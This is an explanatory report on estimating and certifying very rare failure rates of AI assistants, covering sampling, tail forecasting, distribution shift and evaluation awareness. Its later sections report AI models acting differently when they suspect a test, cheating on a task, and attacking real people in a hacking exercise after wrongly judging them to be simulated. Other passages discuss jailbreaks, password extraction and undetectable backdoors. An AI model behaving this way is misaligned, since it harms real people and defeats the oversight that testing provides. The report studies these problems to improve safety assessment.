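The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, hopes to estimate failure rates without observing any failures. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a detector that counts an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal conditions hold at once, where each holds on one input in 100. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. This is too low to measure by testing, but someone who understood the network could calculate it.

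The result depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If a single unusual kind of input triggered all 20 together, the probability could be as high as one in 100. ARC describes a similar error in its own early approach, which worked through a network layer by layer. For example, a network might calculate the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and check whether the two results agree. They always do, but a method that no longer has a record of where the first result came from treats them as two coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of agreement.

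Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton carried out the first systematic tests in 2024. They estimated how often a random input would make a language model choose a particular token next. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that importance sampling over inputs, which favours those most likely to produce the token, gave the best results. Methods based on the network's internals beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

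The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to simpler networks. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, the team conjectures that a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling on anything sampling can estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how large the gain could be. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of about one in a million, sampling would need roughly 10^18 inputs to observe it. Someone who knew the three conditions could measure each separately, using about three million inputs in total.

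In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported beating sampling on one class of networks, wide MLPs with random weights. Its paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events, where the computation needed for N samples was sometimes enough to estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent.

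However, these networks had random weights. Training creates the kinds of dependence that the algorithm ignores, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. Even if ARC succeeds with them, someone still has to build a detector for catastrophic actions, and ARC does not yet know how. It also accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible for some networks, because the general problem is computationally intractable. Its more modest aim is to notice when a model would sometimes cause harm deliberately. For now, the programme cannot provide a failure rate for the assistant.

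### What each method takes for granted

All of these methods need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers, so an outside assessor would usually need the company's cooperation:

| Method | Access and materials | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the original and an altered model | The altered model produces every important kind of failure |
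| Path extrapolation | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line |
| ALE | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | The slope stays the same all the way back |
| SCARCE | Internal activations and labelled failures | The score rises towards every important kind of failure |
| Weighted Ensemble | Internal activations and control over sampling | Enough partial answers are on the way to each kind of failure |
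| Surrogate search | A simulator and the probabilities of normal conditions | The simulator behaves like the real system |
| ARC's programme | All the weights and a catastrophe detector | The calculation captures the relevant dependencies |

Importance sampling also needs a reliable judge, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, whether or not the flags are correct. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate for a prompt with a true failure rate of 10^-4 will be around 0.0011, eleven times too high. And if the judge cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, the estimate will leave it out, however often it appears in the sample.

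In one of ALE's own tests, for example, the model had to write code that would safely reject a malicious file. Direct sampling from two versions of the model had produced 13 failures in 150,000 answers. Reichherzer and colleagues found that all 13 loaded the file safely and failed only because they did not handle an error message. Even a precise estimate of this failure rate would not show how often the model writes dangerous code.

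### When the altered model misses a cluster

Even with a perfect judge, importance sampling can give an estimate that is far too low without any sign of trouble. Suppose that a user asks the assistant about combining two medicines, and it can fail in two ways. It may state a wrong dose, or it may overlook a deadly interaction. Testers build an altered model that often states wrong doses but overlooks the interaction no more often than before:

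| Failure | Original model | Altered model | Expected in 500 altered answers | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 0.000001 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.000005 |
| Missed interaction | 0.000099 | 0.000099 | 0.05 | 1 |

The true failure rate is 10^-4, almost all of it from missed interactions. But in 95 percent of runs, the 500 answers contain no missed interactions. The testers then see about 100 wrong doses and estimate the failure rate at 10^-6, a hundred times too low. Because these failures all have the same weight, the usual formula gives a typical error of only 9 percent for that estimate.

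In the other 5 percent of runs, a missed interaction turns up, and its weight of 1 adds 1/500 to the estimate, making it about 20 times too high. The estimate is exactly right when averaged over many runs, but almost every run is badly wrong. Blending in the original model would not help, because 500 answers from the original would probably not contain a missed interaction either.

Reichherzer and colleagues saw this happen in one task, where direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000 but reweighting the altered model's answers gave a rate 77 times lower. Even the top of the reweighted estimate's 95 percent interval was 50 times too low. None of the failing programs found by direct sampling had appeared among the altered model's failures. In a separate experiment, they pushed the altered model three steps further than usual. The typical error hardly changed, but one estimate became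 283 times too low because a single answer that had supplied nearly all of the total no longer appeared.

Extrapolation can also underestimate the failure rate when the unsafe variant doesn't show every kind of failure the model does. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post imagines a model that calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while its unsafe variant uses only "numbskull". Extrapolating along the path between the two models then predicts one insult per million answers, although the true rate is eleven per million.

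Testers can look for disagreement between methods. In the task where reweighting was 77 times too low, ALE's extrapolation was only 31 percent too high, so the gap between them was a clear warning. In another task, however, both were too low, by factors of 24 and 8. Testers could also build several altered models in different ways, so that they are less likely to all miss the same failures. But Yang and colleagues stress that testers can never prove from the weights they observe that they have seen every important route to a failure.

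### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

A certificate needs an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, but most of these methods provide only a best estimate. Their intervals reflect the variation among the failures that testers found and don't account for failures that the altered model rarely produces.

SCARCE guarantees only a lower bound on the failure rate, but a certificate needs an upper bound. Under SCARCE's assumptions, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the estimate is more than 20 times the true rate. An estimate of 10^-6 therefore supports the claim that the true rate is at least 5 × 10^-8.

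Importance sampling provides a similar guarantee automatically. The estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it is more than 20 times too high in at most 5 percent of runs. If an authority would accept a rate of 10^-6 for a prompt and the estimate is 10^-4, the authority can confidently refuse approval, since the true rate is very likely at least 5 × 10^-6. An estimate of 10^-8 would not justify approval in the same way, because the altered model may have missed a cluster.

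Dietrich and colleagues' method gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound is of little use for very rare failures. With 500 tests and 95 percent confidence, the last term of their formula alone is at least 0.017, while 500 ordinary tests without a failure give a bound of 0.006. Reducing that term to 10^-6 would take at least 8.6 million tests, while 3 million ordinary tests without a failure would give a bound of 10^-6.

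Probabilities must add up to 1, so any distribution that makes some answers more likely than ordinary sampling does must make others less likely. If the failures are among those others, the altered distribution is more likely to miss them. No formula can therefore guarantee that fewer tests will be enough than with ordinary sampling, unless we assume something about where the failures are. Physics may justify such an assumption for a drone, but it is much harder to defend for a general assistant, whose failures may have little in common.

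Most of the language-model results also concern one prompt at a time, whereas the failure probability p is an average over all the prompts users send. Extending these results to unseen prompts requires forecasting, which makes its own assumptions.

Estimates can still reduce the amount of ordinary testing needed. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who starts with more confidence in the assistant needs fewer tests without a failure, and low estimates from several different methods could be one reason for that confidence. The company could check how much weight these estimates deserve by training copies of the assistant to fail in various ways at known, very low rates, then asking a separate team to estimate those rates without telling them what the failures are.

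## Forecasting the worst inputs at deployment scale

Measuring very low elicitation probabilities shows how dangerous each prompt in a test set is. But a test set of 1,000 prompts will probably not include the worst of the million that the assistant receives on launch day. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked how well the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries can predict the highest probability among a hundred times as many. In a summary of the work, they compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down.

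### Three measures of risk

Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50 percent, so it counts only queries that trigger the failure routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − e(x_1)) · (1 − e(x_2)) · ... · (1 − e(x_n)).

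Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, the worst-query risk is 0.1 percent and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. Aggregate risk matters most for ordinary use, but worst-query risk matters more if someone can find the worst query and send it repeatedly.

### Extending a straight line

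The method begins by giving each test query a score,

score = −ln(−ln e),

where e is the query's elicitation probability. The score rises with e and has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue for ever without implying a probability above 100 percent. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
2. Estimate what share of all queries score at least as high as each of them. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest and 1/100 for the tenth.
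3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n queries.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score, which divides −ln e by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^-4. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase gives 2.67 at 10,000 queries, 1.78 at 100,000 and 1.19 at 1 million, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2, 1.7 and 6.5 percent.

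The line also gives the aggregate risk. Averaging e over the whole fitted curve gives a failure probability p of about 1.3 × 10^-6, and the chance of at least one failure follows from that:

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |

The behaviour frequency depends on the threshold chosen. About one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10 percent, and one in 2.4 billion would have a probability above 50 percent.

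More than 90 percent of p in this example comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which barely appear in the test set. If the testers had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries and seen no failures, they could have claimed only that p was at most 0.003. The forecast is more than 2,000 times lower, but it depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

### What extreme value theory supports

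Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a stable shape as the sample grows, the shape must be one of three. Heavy-tailed quantities such as wealth lead to the Fréchet distribution. Many quantities with a fixed upper limit lead to the reversed Weibull distribution. The normal and exponential distributions, among many others, lead to the Gumbel distribution. For distributions in this last group, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold is nearly a straight-line function of the threshold over a short enough stretch of the far tail.

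Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that the scores of a language model's queries are of the Gumbel type, which the theorem does not establish. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, which makes a similar law plausible but doesn't prove it.

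The theorem also does not establish where the straight stretch begins or how long it lasts. The normal distribution is of the Gumbel type, but its tail bends steadily. If the scores in the example followed a normal distribution with the same one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values, the worst of a million queries would have an elicitation probability of 2.2 percent instead of 6.5 percent. If the tail bent the other way, so that each tenfold increase in queries raised the score by 20 percent more than the previous one did, the probability would be 21 percent. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries could look much the same in all three cases.

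Hydrologists have had this problem when forecasting extreme rainfall. *A Critical Review of Probability of Extreme Rainfall* reports that the Gumbel distribution works well for predicting the heaviest rain in five or ten years, but may significantly underestimate the largest events in long records. Someone with only a few years of the same records would have judged it a good fit. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) describes a case in Venezuela. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern there before December 1999, when more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day.

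### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 prompts about each substance, designed to extract information on making or using it. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for another 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

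Across all these settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. The 100,000 prompts per substance allow only one such split, so the 86 percent figure probably comes from fairly few forecasts. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

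Nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were better, typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20, while the log-normal method was off by a factor of more than 300.

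Most of these results rely on a proxy for real harm. For each substance, the researchers wrote one sentence containing dangerous information and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, or a key word within it. This takes little computation because it requires no sampling, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. However, 500 answers are too few to measure elicitation probabilities much below one in 500, so this test provides little evidence about the range where a certifier most needs forecasts.

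Importance sampling could extend the method to rarer failures. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to predict how often the other 70 percent would exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were reliable. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the two may have been very similar because the full set was 309 requests, each worded in 25 ways.

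Jones and colleagues also tested choices that might show a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions, like those a business might give its assistant, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the worse of two options under each. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with twelve for the log-normal method. When they averaged over ten questions at a time, neither method was clearly better. A multiple-choice answer may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

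All the models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The prompts came from a fixed source, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. No forecast extended beyond about a thousand times the size of its test set. For the assistant at full scale, a forecast from a test of 1,000 queries would have to extrapolate to a billion, a million times as many.

### Three sources of error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains mathematically why such forecasts go wrong and divides the error into three parts.

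Part of the forecast error is noise, because the ten highest scores in a small sample vary by chance. In the worked example, suppose the worst of the 1,000 test queries had an elicitation probability about three times higher or lower than 10^-4. A line through the same two points would then forecast 20 percent or 1.3 percent, respectively, for a million queries, instead of 6.5 percent. Fitting the line to ten points reduces the influence of any one of them but does not remove the noise. The usual way of estimating the shares also tilts the line upwards. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast for a hundredfold increase in queries equals the score expected from the worst of 4.6 times as many queries as intended. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

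A second part of the error comes from the bend in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum examined the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would begin its reply with an offensive word, using prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When they forecast for ten times as many prompts, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. An authority could not have corrected these errors by adding a fixed margin.

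The third part arises when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It can only make the forecast too low. If a share r of all queries is of this kind, the chance that m test queries miss it and n later queries include it is

(1 − r)^m · [1 − (1 − r)^n].

Suppose that one query in 100,000 to the assistant is in a dialect that its safety training never covered, and that each such query has a 50 percent chance of eliciting a serious failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them, so the forecast for a million queries remains 6.5 percent. But that million would include about ten of them, which would add 5 × 10^-6 to p and make it almost five times its forecast value. Testers would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one in this dialect, no fewer than in ordinary testing. Extrapolation can therefore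 reduce the number of tests needed only for kinds of input that the test set already contains.

Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat. They again measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and they forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at one or more scales. At each model's worst scale, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The test set of 44 prompts is very small, and the experiment does not show how much of the error came from missing kinds of input and how much from bends in the tail.

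### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula won't help if a model's failures on common inputs reveal little about its failures on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the model's results on the test set to forecast its worst result on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

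The main language experiment is a game in which the model's instructions contain a secret password and users try to extract it. About one prompt in 300 ends with text that a program optimised to defeat the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. After training with 33 passwords, the forecast's squared error on seven new passwords was about 60 times lower, and its typical error fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about two. Training that only made leaks less likely and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

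The training also reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. This is a large safety gain, but it makes the forecast's accuracy nearly irrelevant, since an authority hardly needs to know a probability of 10^-41 to within a factor of two. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the model close to its original state, is a better test of forecasting. Its gains were smaller, with squared error falling 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In all 40 sets, at least one prompt became riskier.

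Training a model to be predictable can also damage it. A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, so the main method blocks adjustments that aim to raise a risk score. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out this safeguard in an early version, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In their first runs on WildChat, a second safeguard, meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour, acted on the wrong token. Forecasts improved at all four model sizes, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts and mostly produced asterisks.

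The models trained in the experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the language experiments scored only a single token of each reply. The method also needs deployment-sized sets of inputs for training. It is therefore more useful to a developer who has to make many forecasts from small test sets than to one who needs a single forecast at a scale nobody can sample.

### Whether a certifier should ask for predictable failures

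An authority might prefer an assistant with predictable failures, because a small test would then reveal more about its behaviour at scale. Structural engineers similarly prefer steel that bends visibly before it breaks over an equally strong material that shatters without warning.

But a predictable model can still fail often. A model that gives a dangerous answer to every question is perfectly predictable, and the runs without the safeguard show that a company could improve its forecasts by making its model worse. An authority that required predictability would therefore have to require it in addition to the threshold θ.

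Training a model on a risk score may also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, a model could learn to keep the password out of the first token of its reply and reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 388 of the replies leaked the password, including 170 that leaked it only after the first token. None leaked it after training. They recommend running such checks with measurements not used in training.

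It would be safer for the authority to test the forecasts and leave the training to the company. Independent testers could collect 100,000 prompts, use a random 1,000 to forecast how bad the worst one is, and repeat this with many random selections. The company would pass if the forecasts were rarely too low by more than a stated factor. This test would expose a bend in the trend between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. It would miss a bend beyond that range and any kind of input absent from the 100,000 prompts.

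An authority would presumably prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low, but Schwarzer and Niekum's training penalises both errors equally. They argue that an overestimate whose size depends on the shape of the tail is not a reliable safety margin, and that it is better to make the forecast accurate and then add a margin. This is sound advice when the authority knows how accurate the forecast is at the relevant scale, but it would not know this at a million times the size of the test set.

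Forecasts may be more useful if the authority approves the assistant in stages. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability during real use and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. After a million uses, the company could measure the elicitation probabilities of a large sample of real queries and forecast the next ten million uses. Each forecast would extrapolate much less than a single forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses.

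## When real inputs differ from test inputs

All the sampling results so far assume that testers know how inputs will arise in real use, and draw or reweight their tests to match. This assumption can fail in four ways. The mix of inputs may change over time or differ between users. A condition that almost never arises in tests may be common for some users. An attacker may pick inputs because they cause failures. And the model may recognise a test and behave differently.

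### Changes in use

A small change in the mix of inputs can in principle greatly change the failure probability p. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and real distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Srivastava (2026) notes in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that the error from using one distribution in place of the other grows at most in proportion to t. For a failure probability, the error is at most t. If 1 percent of the assistant's messages move to topics nobody tested, p could rise by up to 0.01, which is 10,000 times a threshold of 10^-6.

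The rise would usually be far smaller, because the assistant would reach that limit only if it failed on every new message. But to rule out a rise of more than 10^-6 by comparing the two mixes alone, the authority would have to know that they match to one part in a million, and nobody can measure a mix of messages that precisely. Levy and Perl accept that a certified failure rate becomes invalid as soon as real use differs materially from the test conditions.

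Slightly rewording the same requests can change the results. The shifts of 5 to 20 percent that Levy and Perl report come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which tested 160 harmful requests in 20 wordings each. The wordings differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers from 11 models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For most of the models, the safety score was at least 5 percentage points higher under the best wording than under the worst. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 20 points.

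The figures therefore describe the gap between a model's best and worst total scores, not how often a single request switches between refusal and compliance. Individual requests may switch more often than the gap implies, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Chance must also explain some of the gap between the best and worst of 20 scores, but not all of it, since 11 of 45 pairs of wordings differed significantly for a typical model, when chance alone would produce about two. The models tested were also fairly small, not leading ones. However, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites several studies in which sensitivity to wording persisted as models grew.

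Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young worry most about the mismatch between short written scenarios and the work of an agent. In a typical test, a model might read that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in a real office would have to work this out from an email about a new release, received among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would also act through a long series of steps that each look harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary, but it is enough to show that an authority should not certify an assistant's work as an agent based on its answers to questions.

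### A condition that tests almost never meet

Srivastava gives two examples of conditions that are rare in tests but common for some users. A company may test a self-driving car mostly on clear roads and sell it to someone who drives through snow on nearly every trip. Or it may test a language model mostly on polite messages, although some users send almost entirely toxic ones.

In February 2026, Srivastava proved a limit on what testing can reveal in such cases. Write e for the probability that a test input meets the condition (not to be confused with the elicitation probability e(x)) and d for the same probability in real use. Let L be the difference between the average loss when the condition holds and when it does not, where each loss lies between 0 and 1. For any method of estimating the risk in use from m independent tests, the worst-case expected error is at least

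(d · L / 4) · (1 − e)^m.

We can derive this minimum error by imagining two models that behave identically except when the condition holds, in which case only one of them is unsafe. With probability (1 − e)^m, no test meets the condition, so testers see the same results from both models and have to give both the same estimate. But the true risks differ by at least d · L, so the estimate must be wrong by at least half of that on average over the two models. This minimum error is twice as large as Srivastava's, because Srivastava's proof uses a more general but looser inequality.

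Suppose each test input has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the condition, each real input has a 1 percent chance, and the company runs 100,000 tests. The probability that no test meets the condition is (1 − 10^-6)^100,000, or about 0.905. If the unsafe model always fails under the condition and never otherwise, L is 1 and the formula gives a minimum error of 0.0023.

The size of the possible mistake matters more to an authority than this average. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound on p would be 3 × 10^-5, but the unsafe model's failure probability in use is 10^-2, more than 300 times higher. The model would fail about 10,000 times on a launch day with a million uses. The company would need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of meeting the condition at least once.

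### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes the worst case over possible models, so it does not show that any particular model has such a hidden condition. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have one. An assessor with good reason to think hidden conditions are unlikely would make smaller errors on average, but test results of this kind cannot provide that reason.

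The premise most open to doubt is that the two models behave identically whenever the condition is absent. Real faults often affect behavior under other conditions too. A car that fails in heavy snow will probably also drive a little worse in sleet, and testers might notice. The proof also assumes that a single test under the condition is enough to tell the models apart. If it isn't, the fault is harder to find, because testers may meet the condition several times without seeing a failure, but failures in use are also less frequent.

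The formula is hard to use for calculations because e and d are known only for conditions that someone has already thought of. An authority worried about snow can order tests in snow instead of using the formula. The theorem matters most for conditions that nobody has listed, where it shows that an error is possible but not how large it is.

Testers do not have to draw inputs at random, and may let each result guide their next choice. Srivastava's bound for this adaptive testing is

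(e · L / 4) · (1 − m · e).

The proof assumes that bad inputs are scattered over the input space without any pattern, so each new input has probability e of being bad, whatever the testers have learned. In the example, the minimum error is then about 2 × 10^-7, some 10,000 times smaller than before, because bad inputs scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests. The result therefore shows that clever searching cannot beat random sampling when failures have no pattern, but it does not rule out finding a condition like snow, which testers could look for deliberately.

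Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model with unsafe behaviour that no practical amount of testing from the outside would reveal.

Access to the model's internals could help if testers had a probe, a tool that detects from the model's internal state whether the condition holds. Srivastava calculates that with a probe that is right 90 percent of the time, about 154 million inputs from real use and as many test inputs would be enough to estimate the risk in use to within 0.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

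This is less useful than it sounds, because testers who had that many inputs from real use could run the model on them and judge the answers directly, which would take only about 1.8 million inputs by Hoeffding's inequality. Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes also becomes inaccurate when the condition is rare. If the condition holds for 1 percent of inputs and always causes a failure, the same probe leads testers to estimate that the model fails on about 9 percent of inputs that meet the condition, instead of 100 percent. A good probe could help testers choose which inputs to examine, but they would still need to know what real inputs look like.

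### Why attackers need a separate claim

An input that ordinary users never send adds nothing to p, even if it always makes the assistant fail, as with the 200-character string in the earlier example. Attackers try inputs, learn from the refusals and keep whatever works, instead of drawing from the operational distribution. The important question is therefore whether a search can find an input with a high elicitation probability. Once someone posts such an input online, thousands of people with no skill can copy it.

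Levy and Perl leave attackers out of their certificate for this reason. Their statistical method follows aviation in treating failures as random accidents.

A certificate could instead state how much effort testers put into looking for a failure and whether they found one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, already measures this kind of effort. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

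Suppose the assistant's certificate stated that a team of experienced testers, with the same access as an ordinary customer, had searched for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such testers succeed at a constant average rate, the zero-failure bound gives 95 percent confidence that they need at least 67 hours per success on average. That is a modest assurance for a popular product. If 1,000 equally skilled people each attacked it for an hour on launch day, the test result would still be compatible with an average of 15 successes.

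The statement would also need details that a failure probability does not, such as the testers' skills, their tools and how long their conversations with the model could be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that attacks that adapt to a model's replies succeed more often as the conversation gets longer. The effort an attack takes can also fall after the certificate is signed, even if the model stays the same, because attackers share methods and get better tools. An authority could reasonably put an early expiry date on this part of the certificate.

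### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee were weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also gives this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

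A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does believe so, it may not act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model that always recognises tests would still give trustworthy results if it were perfectly invariant.

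Some evidence suggests that current models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.2's behaviour in audits using tools that read its internal state. cheema reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

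*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, could cheat on a task by taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task with an unusually blunt hint. The experiment shows that believing it is being tested can change Fable 5.2's behaviour, but not how often the model cheats in real tasks.

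Thinking that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that when AISI recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

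Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The answer matters to a certifier because gains from better training should carry over to real use, while gains from recognizing tests would not.

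### What awareness implies about use

The figure of 96 percent means that most of the test results come from a situation that Mythos 5.2 might treat differently from real use, so they are weak evidence about what the model does when it does not suspect a test. The figure does not show that the model behaves worse in use.

Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of cases when it does not suspect a test and never fails when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, its failure rate in tests is 0.04 percent, and the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 test runs is 67 percent. If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is close to 1 percent, 25 times the rate in tests.

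Testers might look only at runs in which the system shows no sign of suspecting a test. There would be about 40 of these in 1,000 runs. If none contained a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate in such runs would be about 7 percent. Srivastava's theorem poses no obstacle here, because these runs are common enough that even 100 tests would very probably include at least one.

But a model may suspect that it is in a test without showing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the Beam model states that it is in a test, and warns that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware. If a model recognises nearly every test but mentions it only sometimes, it may be unaware in far fewer than 4 percent of runs, and testers would not know which ones.

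### Building tests from real use

Tests that resemble real use are harder for models to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares traditional tests with tests built from real traffic. Models stated that they were in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from traditional alignment tests, but in 0.018 percent of real traffic. In tests built from real traffic, all three measures of awareness stayed within 2.6 times the rates in real traffic.

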